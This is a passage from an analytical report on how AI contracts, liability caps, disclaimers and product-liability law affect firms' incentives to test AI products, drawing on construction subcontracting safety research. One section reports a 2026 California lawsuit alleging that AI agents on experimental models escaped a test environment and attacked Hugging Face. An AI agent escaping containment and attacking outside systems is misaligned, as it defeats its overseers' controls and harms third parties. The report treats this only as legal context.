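Mack describes the AI contracts only as "a sampling" and doesn't give their number or explain how TermScout chose them. If there were 50, chosen at random, the 88% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the gap between 88% and 81% could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gap in documentation warranties, but an unrepresentative sample could. The figures also don't separate base-model developers from application builders, and they show how common caps are but not how large.

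With those limits in mind, the lopsided caps look like normal software practice, because ordinary vendors also cap their own liability almost twice as often as they cap their customers'. AI contracts seem to differ mainly in their warranties.

#### Negotiated contracts

Large customers can often negotiate better terms than the standard ones. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a September 2026 guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, covers contracts in which a vendor uses AI to produce work for a customer. It reports that the market has not settled on one approach, and that sophisticated customers increasingly ask for accuracy standards, testing obligations and real remedies. The guide recommends assigning each risk to the party that controls it. The vendor would be liable for faults in what it delivers, usually up to a general cap, with higher caps for matters such as data protection. The customer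 would be responsible for its own data and modifications, and for any agreed safeguard it fails to carry out.

This is sensible in general, but the last item could cause trouble for the notes summariser. If the contract requires a doctor to check every summary against the record, and a busy doctor misses the omitted allergy, the builder can argue that the hospital failed to perform the agreed check. If the argument succeeds, the hospital bears the whole loss, and the builder has less reason to find out how often its summaries omit allergies or how often doctors notice. Before signing, the hospital would want to know whether its doctors can realistically carry out these checks.

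### Disclaimers and their price

Unlike a cap, which limits a claim, a disclaimer may leave the customer without one. Suppose the application builder's manual says the summariser can handle records of up to 200 pages, but the summariser leaves out an allergy on page 150. If the builder has warranted that the product matches its documentation, the hospital only has to show that it doesn't. Without the warranty, the hospital may have to prove that the builder was negligent, which is harder and more expensive. The warranty also gives the builder a reason to test the summariser on a 200-page record before publishing the manual.

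Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six consumer services promised accuracy, performance or stability in their terms, to free or paying users. All six made users liable for outputs and accepted no liability themselves. Two people separately coded each set of terms using 59 questions and resolved their disagreements with an adjudicator, so the findings probably describe the documents reliably. However, most of the disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows, and European consumer law may not allow all of them.

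Treude found much the same among coding tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both assign the checking to the user. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, and under Anthropic's consumer terms, use of the service is "solely at your own risk".

#### The 8 to 20 per cent premium

Disclaimers also cost the party that insists on them. If an owner refuses responsibility for its soil survey, a contractor that hits unexpected rock has to pay for the extra digging. The contractor can't control what is underground, so it either buys insurance or raises its bid. The owner then pays for the risk even if there is no rock.

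In *Construction contracts and risk allocation*, Zaghloul and Hartman (2002) surveyed more than 300 owners, contractors and consultants in Canada and the United States about the five most common disclaimer clauses. These clauses cover uncertain working conditions, delays, indemnification, liquidated damages (fixed sums for finishing late) and the adequacy of the contract documents. More than 75% of respondents' contracts contained at least one of them.

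The average premium for these clauses ranged from 8% to 20%. The low figure applied when contractors did not badly need work, the job was simple, the design was complete, and the parties had negotiated a contract that the owner administered fairly. The high figure applied when all of these conditions were reversed. Trust seemed to matter a great deal, since respondents rated the risk from the clauses at 4.4 out of 5 when the parties distrusted each other and 2.3 when they trusted each other.

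The estimate is close to those Hartman and Khan reported in 1998, but all of this work came from the same circle of researchers at the University of Calgary, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. More importantly, the 2002 figures are what people in the industry said the clauses cost. Zaghloul and Hartman did not compare bids for the same project with and without a disclaimer, which would be a much better test. The true premium could be well outside the range.

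There seems to be no similar estimate for AI. An application builder that bears more risk because of a developer's disclaimer might charge hospitals more, or it might underestimate the risk and charge nothing extra. If it does charge more, the premium is only money set aside for a loss. The builder can raise its price without testing anything, just as a contractor can add 10% to its bid without learning more about the ground.

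### Insurance that names another firm

A general contractor often requires a subcontractor to add it to the subcontractor's liability policy as an "additional insured". If the passer-by sues over the falling plank, the general contractor can then claim directly on that policy. This is often more useful than an indemnity from the subcontractor, because an insurer is more likely to have the money.

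Additional insured coverage can also get around the anti-indemnity statutes. SDV reports that New York's statute does not extend to insurance, so a general contractor there may be able to get from a policy the protection that an indemnity could not give it. Colorado allows such coverage only for liability arising from the subcontractor's own acts or omissions. Montana and New Mexico also apply their restrictions to additional insureds, but both exempt insurance bought for a specific project.

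A hospital could likewise ask the summariser's builder to add the hospital to the builder's insurance policy. The analyst would need to check whether the policy covers bodily injury from AI outputs, and how much cover remains if several hospitals share it. If the insurer pays a claim, it may recover some of the loss by charging the builder higher premiums in later years.

### Claims that contracts can't remove

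The patient never agreed to any of these terms, so neither the liability cap between the hospital and the builder nor the disclaimers further upstream limit what the patient can claim. Contracts between firms can shift the final cost from one to another, but an injured outsider can still sue whichever firm they choose. Whether the claim succeeds depends on the law of negligence and product liability.

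#### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. No contract can limit the claim. Blycha, Myint and colleagues note in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

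The directive can make companies at several layers liable. The application builder would normally be the manufacturer of the summariser. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. A base model could be such a component. Its developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product, for instance because the builder's software cut the page that mentioned the allergy. A fine-tuner also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then supplies it.

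If several firms are liable, the patient can recover full compensation from any one of them. That firm can then seek contributions from the others, a right called recourse. The directive lets a manufacturer waive this right by contract against the supplier of a software component if the supplier is a small or very small firm. A start-up that fine-tunes models could use such a waiver to avoid reimbursing the manufacturer, though the patient could still claim against it. The waiver rule doesn't cover large developers. They might get the same result with an ordinary liability cap, but this is less clear and will depend on national law.

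The directive compensates people rather than businesses, so a hospital that loses money because the summariser fails has to rely on its contract. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If an application builder puts such a model into its product, the builder can be liable for the model's defects, but the model's maker can't.

#### The United States

US product liability law varies by state, and the decisions on AI are mostly early ones. The most important for upstream firms is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long, intimate conversations with AI characters on the app Character.AI. She sued both the company behind the app and Google.

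Character.AI argued that strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, could not apply to its chatbot because the chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. The court rejected this argument in May 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. But it treated the chatbot as a product only for claims about the app's design, not about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The ruling therefore might not cover a wrong statement in a patient summary, but it might cover software that cut off the relevant page.

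The court also allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component part to proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the court relied on allegations that Google had contributed technology to the app and given its developer access to essential infrastructure. If those allegations were true, Google had "substantially participated in integrating its models into Character A.I." In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson strongly disagreed and denied that the company had created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

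I would be wrong to read this as a rule that base-model developers pay.

The ruling came before trial, when the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the case later settled. Google's ties to the app were also unusually close. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes how Character.AI grew out of work at Google, which later licensed the startup's technology, hired key engineers and provided cloud services. A developer that only sells API access to thousands of customers would have a better defence.

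The emphasis on participation could also make a developer easier to sue if it helps an application builder integrate and test its model, because that help may count as taking part in the integration. Helping adds less risk if the model itself is defective, because a component maker can then be liable even if it took no part.

Other cases have dealt with firms closer to the user. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline, as the deployer, had to pay. They also cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using it. If that claim succeeds, Workday might have to pay as the application builder.

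Many of the newest suits concern a developer's own product. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe thirteen suits filed against OpenAI within two days in October, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Florida had already sued in June, with claims including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These suits mainly concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds and offers to the public. They may well give OpenAI a reason to test ChatGPT, but they won't settle whether OpenAI pays when another firm's product fails.

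#### People of California v. OpenAI Foundation

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over harm from testing itself. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the public shares.

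The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. In early December the case appeared to be at its opening stage, with no reported ruling on the allegations or the legal theory.

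Four nonprofit groups brought a related case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court that month. They ask for court orders in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

No series of caps protects a developer from claims like these, because the alleged harm came from its own experiments, not from a product that other firms had adapted. If the suits succeed, developers will have a stronger reason to contain dangerous tests, but not necessarily to check whether a model omits allergies.

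### When the firm that owes the money can't pay

Even if the patient sues the base-model developer directly and wins the full $1 million, the developer may not bear the loss. If the application builder has given it a broad, uncapped and enforceable indemnity, the developer can demand the whole sum from the builder.

But the builder can pay only what it has. If the builder's assets and insurance total $300,000, the developer recovers at most that much and bears the other $700,000. This adds another limit to the earlier calculation, so a firm recovers the smallest of what it has paid, the cap, and what the other firm can pay.

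Character.AI shows how quickly that last figure can change. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that in October 2026 it entered Chapter 11, the US procedure for court protection from creditors, and put itself up for sale. Anyone holding an indemnity from a company in that position may have to join its other creditors and accept a fraction of the amount owed.

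The builder's shortage of money affects both firms' incentives to test. A builder with $300,000 can lose no more than that, whether the harm is $1 million or $50 million, so it has little financial reason to test for the worst failures. The developer, if outsiders can sue it, has more reason to test when its customers are poor. An analyst who reads only the indemnity would misjudge both incentives.

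## What construction shows about passing risk to other firms

In the last section's example, liability caps left the hospital with 80% of a loss it could do little to prevent. In theory, contracts like that make products less safe, because the firms that could prevent the harm save little by doing so. There seems to be no large study of whether this happens in AI. In construction, researchers have studied for decades how injury rates vary with the way contractors subcontract work. They have also studied what happens when a powerful firm tries to make the firms it hires safer.

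### Injuries along the subcontracting chain

The most detailed US figures come from *Measuring Injuries Along the Subcontracting Chain in the U.S. Construction Industry* (Conner, Purifoy and colleagues, 2024), a report for CPWR, the research arm of the building trades unions. The report links two mandatory government surveys. The census of construction records how much work a contractor receives from other contractors and how much it passes on, while the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses counts injuries. The linked data contain about 18,000 records of individual business locations for 2007, 2012 and 2017, which span a boom, a slump and a period in between.

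The team sorted the contractors into four types by whether they were above or below that year's median for work received from other contractors and for work passed on. Up-chain contractors get their work from owners and pass much of it on, as a general contractor does. Mid-chain contractors get much of their work from other contractors and pass some of it on, like the electrical firm that hires a fire-alarm specialist. Down-chain contractors also work mainly for other contractors but do the work themselves, like the cable crew. Off-chain contractors work directly for owners and do nearly everything themselves. A plumber might be down-chain when fitting pipes in a new house and off-chain when doing repairs, so each contractor's type reflects most of its work over the year.

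| Type of contractor | Work received from other contractors | Work passed to other contractors | All reported injuries | Injuries costing days of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-chain | 2.4% | 24.9% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Off-chain | 1.4% | 1.5% | 4% lower (not significant) | No difference |
| Mid-chain | 74.0% | 16.9% | 8% higher | 6% higher (not significant) |
| Down-chain | 82.1% | 1.0% | 9% higher | 11% higher |

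The two work columns give averages, as a percentage of the value of the work the contractor kept. The injury columns compare each type with up-chain contractors after adjusting for other differences between them.

The adjustment is necessary because large firms have more injuries than small ones, and roofers get hurt more often than electricians. Conner and colleagues used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than a simple model of chance would predict. In simplified form, their model is:

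ln(expected injuries) = *a* + *b* × (contractor type) + *d* × ln(employees) + other factors

The other factors include the year, the state and its unemployment rate, the broad trade, the share of manual workers, and the use of temporary staff and rented equipment. Raising *e* to the power *b* gives the ratio of injuries at one type of contractor to injuries at an otherwise similar up-chain contractor. For down-chain contractors the ratio was 1.089, or about 9% more injuries.

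That is a fairly small difference. US construction had 2.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2022. If up-chain contractors had that rate, down-chain contractors would have about 2.6, which is one extra injury a year for every 470 workers. The report gives no margin of error, but the significance level implies a range no wider than about 2% to 16%. Differences between trades are much larger, with 7.1 injuries per 100 workers in framing and 1.6 in electrical work. A contractor's place in the chain seems to affect its injury rate, but less than its trade does.

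The study also provides little evidence about the smallest crews. The average business in the linked data had between 45 and 75 employees, depending on the year, compared with about 10 in the industry as a whole. Small firms are the most likely to leave injuries unreported, so the true difference may be larger. The surveys cover a contractor's whole year rather than individual projects, so they can't show whether a fourth-tier crew has more injuries than a second-tier one.

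### More dangerous tasks or less care

The 9% difference has at least two possible explanations. Contractors near the owner may pass work to firms that take less care, or they may pass on the tasks that are more dangerous no matter who does them.

Suppose fitting out offices causes 1 injury per 100 workers a year and roofing causes 4. A general contractor does the offices itself and hires a roofing firm that is as careful as the contractor would have been. The roofing firm has four times the contractor's injury rate, but subcontracting has made nobody less safe. If the contractor pays so little that the roofers skip their harnesses, the roofing rate might rise from 4 to 5. Only that extra injury per 100 workers is due to subcontracting. An analyst who surveyed both firms would find rates of 1 and 5, but couldn't tell from them how much of the gap came from the danger of roofing and how much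 from subcontracting.

The model adjusts for trade, but its categories are too broad to solve this problem. It puts foundations, framing and roofing into a single category, although framers had 7.1 injuries per 100 workers in 2022 and roofers had 3.9. Differences in tasks within such a category could easily produce a gap of 9%.

Differences in tasks may not fully explain why up-chain contractors had few injuries. Off-chain contractors keep almost all their work, including the dangerous parts, yet they had about the same injury rate. If up-chain contractors had few injuries only because they had handed the dangerous parts to someone else, off-chain contractors should have had more. This is only a hint, because off-chain contractors may do smaller and simpler jobs.

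Conner and colleagues favour the task explanation but say their evidence can't rule out others, such as poor coordination among many firms on one site. They also didn't examine whether subcontracting increases the total number of injuries. The study is therefore of limited use in predicting how AI firms will handle testing. If general contractors merely hand dangerous jobs to competent specialists, their behaviour gives no reason to expect AI firms to neglect tests.

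#### Evidence from whole regions and single trades

Regional studies are better suited to that last question, because if a dangerous task only moves from one firm to another in the same state, the state's total number of injuries should stay the same. Conner and colleagues describe an earlier study of US states from 1977 to 1997, in which Azari-Rad, Philips and Thompson-Dawson found that injury rates rose as contractors passed on a larger share of their work. Yung found a similar relationship among Chinese provinces between 1994 and 2000, and also found that safety was related to the enforcement of safety rules.

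These results suggest that subcontracting adds injuries as well as shifting them between firms. But a state where subcontracting grows may also be changing in other ways, such as attracting less experienced workers during a boom. State averages also can't show whether the extra injuries happened at the firms that received the work.

Case studies suggest a plausible way that subcontracting could cause injuries. In a study of tile-setters in Sydney, extra tiers of subcontracting split a skilled trade among less skilled workers. Competition lowered pay, and firms pushed each person to do more work and hired more undocumented workers, which harmed safety. A study of one trade in one city can't show how common this is, but the regional and case studies together make it unlikely that the whole difference comes from the tasks.

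#### Two studies from Korea

In *In-house Contractors' Exposure to Risks and Determinants of Industrial Accidents*, Shin (2021) measured exposure to hazards separately from accidents. The data came from a 2018 survey of non-construction workplaces in Korea with at least 50 employees. In-house contractors, which work at a client's site, had more workers exposed to hazards such as chemicals and dangerous tools than client companies did. This is direct evidence that clients pass dangerous tasks to contractors.

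Among the 1,291 workplaces that handled hazardous chemicals, in-house contractors also had more accidents. After adjusting for size, industry and workforce, their odds of having at least one in a year were about 2.3 times those of client companies. Adjusting for exposure too reduced this to about 1.9, so more dangerous tasks seem to explain some of the gap but not most of it. But the exposure measure counts the workers exposed to each hazard without measuring its severity, so it may miss much of what makes a task dangerous. Among all 4,088 workplaces, accidents did not differ significantly between contractors and client companies.

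A change in Korean law allows a more direct test because it altered who was responsible for safety but not the tasks. From 2017, manufacturers with more than 500 workers on a site, including contract workers, had to investigate, monitor and report the contract workers' working conditions. Those workers also gained a legal basis for suing the manufacturer, and the safety agency began to publish the manufacturer's name when one of them was injured. The threshold was based on the 2016 workforce, so firms could not avoid the rules by cutting workers later.

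In the working paper *Outsourcing Workplace Safety*, Ha (2021) compared workplaces just above 500 workers with those just below. Workplaces above the threshold cut their contract workers by 14% to 18% (Ha's figures vary) and did not hire significantly more people directly, but their own production employees worked 2.8% longer. These workplaces also spent more on safety and placed fewer workers in risky facilities. This is what one would expect if manufacturers had been using contractors partly to avoid safety costs.

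Injuries also fell, from about 6 to 5.5 per 10,000 workers, but this is much weaker evidence. The 122 workplaces just above the threshold in Ha's sample probably employed around 70,000 people in total, so the drop amounts to about three fewer injuries a year, and one bad accident could have reversed it. The newly named firms also had a reason not to report injuries. The effects on hiring and safety spending are more convincing, and they are also more relevant to predicting testing, which is a kind of safety spending.

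### When a powerful firm raises other firms' standards

A general contractor can also use its power to make subcontractors safer, for example through the flow-down clauses described earlier. A subcontractor that wants the job has to accept the general contractor's safety rules.

In *Flow-down of safety from general contractors to subcontractors working on commercial construction* (2021), Dale, Barrera and colleagues tested whether this works on large projects run by six general contractors with exemplary safety programmes. On their first day, workers filled in a survey about their previous project, and after at least 30 days they filled in another about the current one. The researchers analysed 1,279 surveys from employees of 80 subcontractors. The main measure was "safety climate", workers' rating of how seriously a firm takes safety, on a scale from 0 to 100.

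Workers rated the exemplary general contractors much higher than the ones they had worked under before. They also rated their own employer, their co-workers and their crew's behaviour higher, but their reports of their own behaviour did not change.

Dale and colleagues identified 18 safety requirements that general contractors imposed on subcontractors, all stricter than federal rules. Examples include weekly safety talks and tying off at all times when working six feet or more above the ground. Each general contractor imposed between 8 and 17 of them. Subcontractors with 50 or fewer workers had to change their existing policies the most, especially on paperwork and protective equipment.

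It is less clear that the small subcontractors became safer. Their workers' ratings did not improve significantly, and the results section says the findings did not support the hypothesis that small firms would improve. The discussion section says they did, mainly because overall scores rose and the difference between small and large firms was not statistically significant. A real improvement at small firms could have gone undetected, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there was one. The study also measured opinions rather than injuries, and the researchers did not check how fully the subcontractors carried out the new policies.

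*The limits of influence* (2012) found clearer signs that buyers can influence suppliers. Walters, Wadsworth and colleagues interviewed managers and workers at London's Olympic Park, another large building project, several oil tanker companies and a company that managed container ships. On the building projects and tankers, buyers wrote safety requirements into contracts, helped suppliers meet them through training and coordination, and monitored the results. These efforts had a positive influence on suppliers' safety practices.

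In container shipping, by contrast, the owners of the goods rarely asked about safety on board, because they had no business interest in doing so and were too far removed from the ship's management to influence it. The ship's charterers and owners had some influence, but it worked alongside public regulation.

Walters and colleagues found "no evidence" that pressure from buyers works without regulation or inspection, but they had no comparable case without regulation, so they couldn't rule it out. They also chose cases where they expected buyers to have a good influence, and most of the companies had better safety records than their industries did. At a typical building site, where the buyer mainly wants a low price, the buyer's influence could be much smaller or could make safety worse.

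Even at these sites, the researchers were struck more by the imbalance of power between buyers and suppliers than by any partnership. A general contractor can use that power to impose an unfair indemnity on a subcontractor or to insist that its workers wear harnesses. Its choice probably depends on whether it loses anything when the subcontractor has accidents.

### Avoiding supervision for fear of liability

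A powerful firm may have a reason to keep its distance from contractors even when it could easily improve safety. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people, four of whom worked for an on-site contractor. The US workplace safety regulator then commissioned the John Gray Institute to study contract labour in the petrochemical industry. The institute surveyed plant managers, contractors, plant employees and contract workers, and carried out nine case studies.

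The institute concluded that fear of "co-employment" liability was a major obstacle to safety. If a plant trained a contractor's workers and directed their work, a court might treat the plant as their employer too, with an employer's duties to them. The plant could reduce this legal risk by leaving training and supervision to the contractor, even though its own staff knew more about the chemicals and equipment.

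This can discourage a firm from supervising. Suppose, for example, that there is a 2% chance of an accident that would cost $10 million, and supervision would reduce the chance to 1%. A court would make the plant pay 10% of the loss if it had not supervised and 50% if it had.

| The plant's choice | Chance of accident | Total expected loss | Plant's share | Plant's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
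| Stay away | 2% | $200,000 | 10% | $20,000 |
| Supervise | 1% | $100,000 | 50% | $50,000 |

Supervision would halve the expected loss but leave the plant $30,000 worse off, even before paying the supervisors, because the plant is liable for a larger share of the loss if it gets involved. If it had to pay 50% either way, supervising would cut its expected cost from $100,000 to $50,000.

The law can create this problem even when it is meant to make the stronger firm responsible. In *Marshall v. Knutson Construction Company*, a US appeals court held that a general contractor is responsible for safety violations it could reasonably be expected to prevent "by reason of its supervisory capacity". This gives a general contractor that already controls the site a good reason to use its authority, but a firm that can choose how much authority to have may choose less to limit its responsibility.

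The evidence for this mechanism is disputed. The petrochemical industry rejected the institute's criticisms of its safety training, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PETROCHEM HEALTH, SAFETY TRAINING AT ISSUE* (1991), and critics questioned whether the surveyed workers were representative. The economist James Rebitzer analysed some of the survey data in more detail and supported the institute's overall conclusion, but his analysis would share any bias in who answered. However, confusion about training also appears in later research, where the Upjohn Institute, a US centre for employment research, lists uncertainty about who should train contract workers as a core topic.

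In one of the institute's own case studies, which it held up as an example of best practice, the company took part in every aspect of contract workers' safety, including training them and selecting contractors. Liability may therefore discourage supervision without preventing it, particularly where an accident could destroy the company's own plant.

AI developers could face the same choice, because the Character.AI ruling may make it easier to sue developers that help application builders test their products. A developer could avoid that risk by publishing a model card and leaving product testing to the builder. There is no comparable survey of AI developers' reasons, so this is only a possibility.

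### Relying on someone else's check at Grenfell Tower

Checks can also fail when every firm believes another has done them. The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, in June 2017 killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the building in combustible cladding, and the flames spread rapidly up the outside. The refurbishment had an architect, a main contractor, a specialist cladding subcontractor and a fire safety consultant. The local authority's building control department also had to approve the work.

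The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) concluded that everyone involved in choosing the materials thought someone else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe. Building control should have identified any errors in the design or materials before work began, but it did not. The inquiry found that many of the organisations made errors, at many points in the project.

More checkers do not necessarily make a project safer if each relies on the others. Suppose four firms independently review the cladding, and each has a 70% chance of noticing that it is unsuitable. The chance that all four miss the problem is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If each firm instead assumes that the others have looked and only glances at the paperwork, its chance of noticing might fall to 10%. The chance that all four miss the problem is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A single firm that knew it was solely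 responsible, and so checked with the original 70% chance of noticing, would have a 30% chance of missing it.

This differs from deliberately saving money at someone else's expense, because a firm that sincerely believes a test has been done won't run it even if it would have to pay for every death. Grenfell therefore supports the rival explanation from the start of this report, that firms fail to run tests because they don't know the tests are needed. The inquiry also found that manufacturers had manipulated fire tests and misled their customers about the results, so even a conscientious architect would have had unreliable documents to work with.

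Large-scale fire tests in Britain cover a complete section of wall, and changing the panel or the insulation can change the result. Similarly, a guardrail that works well on plain requests may fail once an application adds retrieved documents. An application builder that cites the base model's safety scores for its own product is making much the same mistake as a contractor that uses a fire certificate for a different wall.

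### How far the comparison applies to AI

As the indemnities showed, construction firms usually pass risk to their suppliers, while AI firms usually pass it to their customers. If bargaining power explains both patterns, the firm that can more easily find another partner sets the terms, whether it is buying or selling.

Some of the evidence fits the bargaining power explanation, since large AI customers have more bargaining power and can often get better terms than the standard ones. But bargaining power can't explain everything. Free models usually come with no warranty, even though someone who releases one on a website with thousands of alternatives has almost no power over the people who download it. Sellers of ordinary online software also limit their own liability much more often than their customers', though many of these sellers face plenty of competition.

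Another likely reason is that the seller of a cheap, standard product can't see what each customer will do with it. A general contractor knows what the roofer will build, but a developer that sells access to a model may not know whether a customer is using it to summarise patients' allergies or write birthday cards, so it can't set a price that reflects the risk.

Comparing contracts for which the two explanations predict different outcomes would help to separate them. If a small developer sells a standard model to a huge hospital group, the group's bargaining power should leave the risk with the developer, while the developer's difficulty in seeing how the model is used should leave it with the hospitals. If a dominant developer builds a custom tool for a small clinic, the predictions are reversed. Until someone makes this comparison, it seems reasonable to assume that both explanations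 matter.

For testing, whether risk passes upstream or downstream matters less than whether the firm left with the loss can prevent it. A roofing firm that has to pay for its workers' falls can at least make them wear harnesses. A hospital can improve how its doctors check a model's summaries, but it can't change the model's weights. Passing risk downstream may therefore be reasonable for mistakes in how people use a product and much worse for faults in the model itself.

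The direction also affects who could raise standards. On the building projects and tankers, the powerful firm was a buyer that could refuse to hire an unsafe supplier. A national hospital system might have the same power over an application builder. A small clinic is more like the furniture importer, several contracts away from the firm whose work it depends on. Powerful model developers can use other methods, such as testing customers' fine-tunes or cutting off customers' access, but they don't work inside the hospital and may prefer not to know too much about what happens there.

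#### One defect in thousands of products

A model developer is more like the maker of a building material, such as a cladding panel, than like a subcontractor, because a fault in a base model may affect every product built on it. After the Grenfell fire, hundreds of other tall buildings in England turned out to have similar cladding.

The larger scale makes missing tests more harmful, but it can also give the developer more reason to test. In the earlier example, the developer bore 0.5% of a $1 million loss, or $5,000. If the same fault caused one such injury in each of 1,000 products, the total loss would be $1 billion and the developer's share would be $5 million, so it would gain from a $100,000 test that found the fault in time. A fault that appeared only in the notes summariser would still cost the developer $5,000. The construction comparison therefore probably understates the developer's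 incentive to test for widespread faults, but not for faults that depend on a single use.

#### Inspectors, codes and insurance

Construction has detailed codes and officials who can inspect work and stop it. Many AI products reach users without anything comparable. The CPWR study found an injury gap despite construction's safeguards, so passing on risk could have a greater effect in AI. The evidence that powerful buyers can help comes from industries that already had outside inspectors, and it may not apply to products that nobody inspects. Approval processes can also be inadequate, as Grenfell showed.

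Construction firms must also insure their workers against injury, and a firm's premiums may rise after a claim. Conner and colleagues report that these premiums made up 5.0% of construction firms' labour costs in 2005, compared with 1.9% in all industries. The premiums give contractors a reason to prevent injuries, but also to hand dangerous work to someone else. AI firms face no similar automatic cost. If an application builder's software harms a patient, the patient is not its employee and may never learn that software was involved.

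#### Counting the harm

Construction injuries are easier to count than model failures. A broken leg usually leaves a medical record and an absent worker, even if the employer fails to report it. When an AI-generated summary omits a patient's allergy, the doctor may remember it anyway or prescribe a different drug for another reason, and no one will know that the software failed. If the patient reacts badly, the hospital may record a prescribing error instead of a software fault.

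The problem is likely to be worse in AI, because firms that cannot see their failures will underestimate the value of testing for them. Unseen failures also make the problem harder to measure. Conner and colleagues could compare 18,000 records because the government collects injury counts from contractors in every state. Without similar counts for AI products, no one can say whether the difference between layers is 9%, 90% or zero. It is easier to find out which tests each firm has run and what it would have gained by running the others.

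## Calculating whether a firm gains from testing

An analyst who knows which tests a firm can run and what share of a loss it would bear needs only a few more numbers to calculate whether the firm gains from a test. Most of these numbers are guesses, but rough guesses are often good enough.

### The testing rule

A firm gains from a test if the fall in the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss the firm would bear, is greater than the cost of the test:

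Δ*p* × (*D* + *R* + *S*) > *c*

Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of harm. *D* is what the firm would pay in damages and other direct costs, after any caps, indemnities and insurance. *R* is the cost of a worse reputation, such as higher insurance premiums or trouble recruiting staff, and *S* is the profit the firm would lose from customers leaving. *c* is the full cost of the test, including staff time and any delay to the product. The left side is *b*, the firm's part of the benefit. Replacing the firm's losses in the brackets with everyone's losses gives *B*, the total benefit.

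Δ*p* is often smaller than people expect, because a test prevents harm only if several conditions all hold. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the notes summariser has a serious fault, a 50% chance that the test would find it, and an 80% chance that the firm would then fix it. An unfixed fault has a 25% chance of badly harming a patient. The test therefore lowers the probability of harm by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.02, from 5% to 3%. Even with a very good test, Δ*p* is zero if nobody can fix the faults it finds.

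*R* and *S* depend largely on what buyers know. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, fully informed buyers would pay more for safer products, and firms would then make products safe enough even without liability law. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews economic models in which firms' care tends to fall further below the efficient level the less buyers can see of a product's safety. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also concludes that the prospect of losing business protects a firm's customers better than it protects outsiders. Both problems apply to the summariser, because the hospital can't easily see how often the tool omits allergies, and the patient isn't the buyer.

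A good test result may also win customers. The profit from those customers belongs on the left side but is not multiplied by Δ*p*, because the firm earns it even if no patient would have been harmed.

### Why neither firm tests the notes summariser

All the figures in this example are invented. An omitted allergy would cause $5 million of harm in total. For $40,000, the fine-tuner could compare the model before and after its medical training, which would cut the probability of harm by 2 percentage points. A contract caps the fine-tuner's liability at $25,000, while the hospital would bear $3 million of the harm. An equally effective test would cost the hospital $150,000, because it has neither the earlier version of the model nor the training data. It would have to assemble cases from real records and pay doctors to mark the results.

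| | Fine-tuner | Hospital | Everyone, if the fine-tuner tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss borne | $25,000 | $3,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Expected saving (2% of the loss) | $500 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the test | $40,000 | $150,000 | $40,000 |
| Gain from testing | −$39,500 | −$90,000 | +$60,000 |

Neither firm tests, although the fine-tuner's test would save two and a half times its cost. The application builder, the patient and others bear the remaining $1,975,000 of the loss, which is counted only in the last column.

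Damage to its reputation and lost sales might make testing worthwhile for the fine-tuner, but only if they were large. If it makes $300,000 a year in profit and an incident would halve that for three years, it would lose another $450,000. Including this loss adds $9,000 to the expected saving from testing. The total is then $9,500, still far below the $40,000 cost.

Leaving reputation and sales aside again, the fine-tuner would break even on testing if the cap were $40,000 ÷ 0.02 = $2 million. A smaller increase in the cap wouldn't lead it to test. With a cap of $500,000, for example, the hospital could recover more after an accident, but the fine-tuner would save only $10,000 by testing, so it still wouldn't test.

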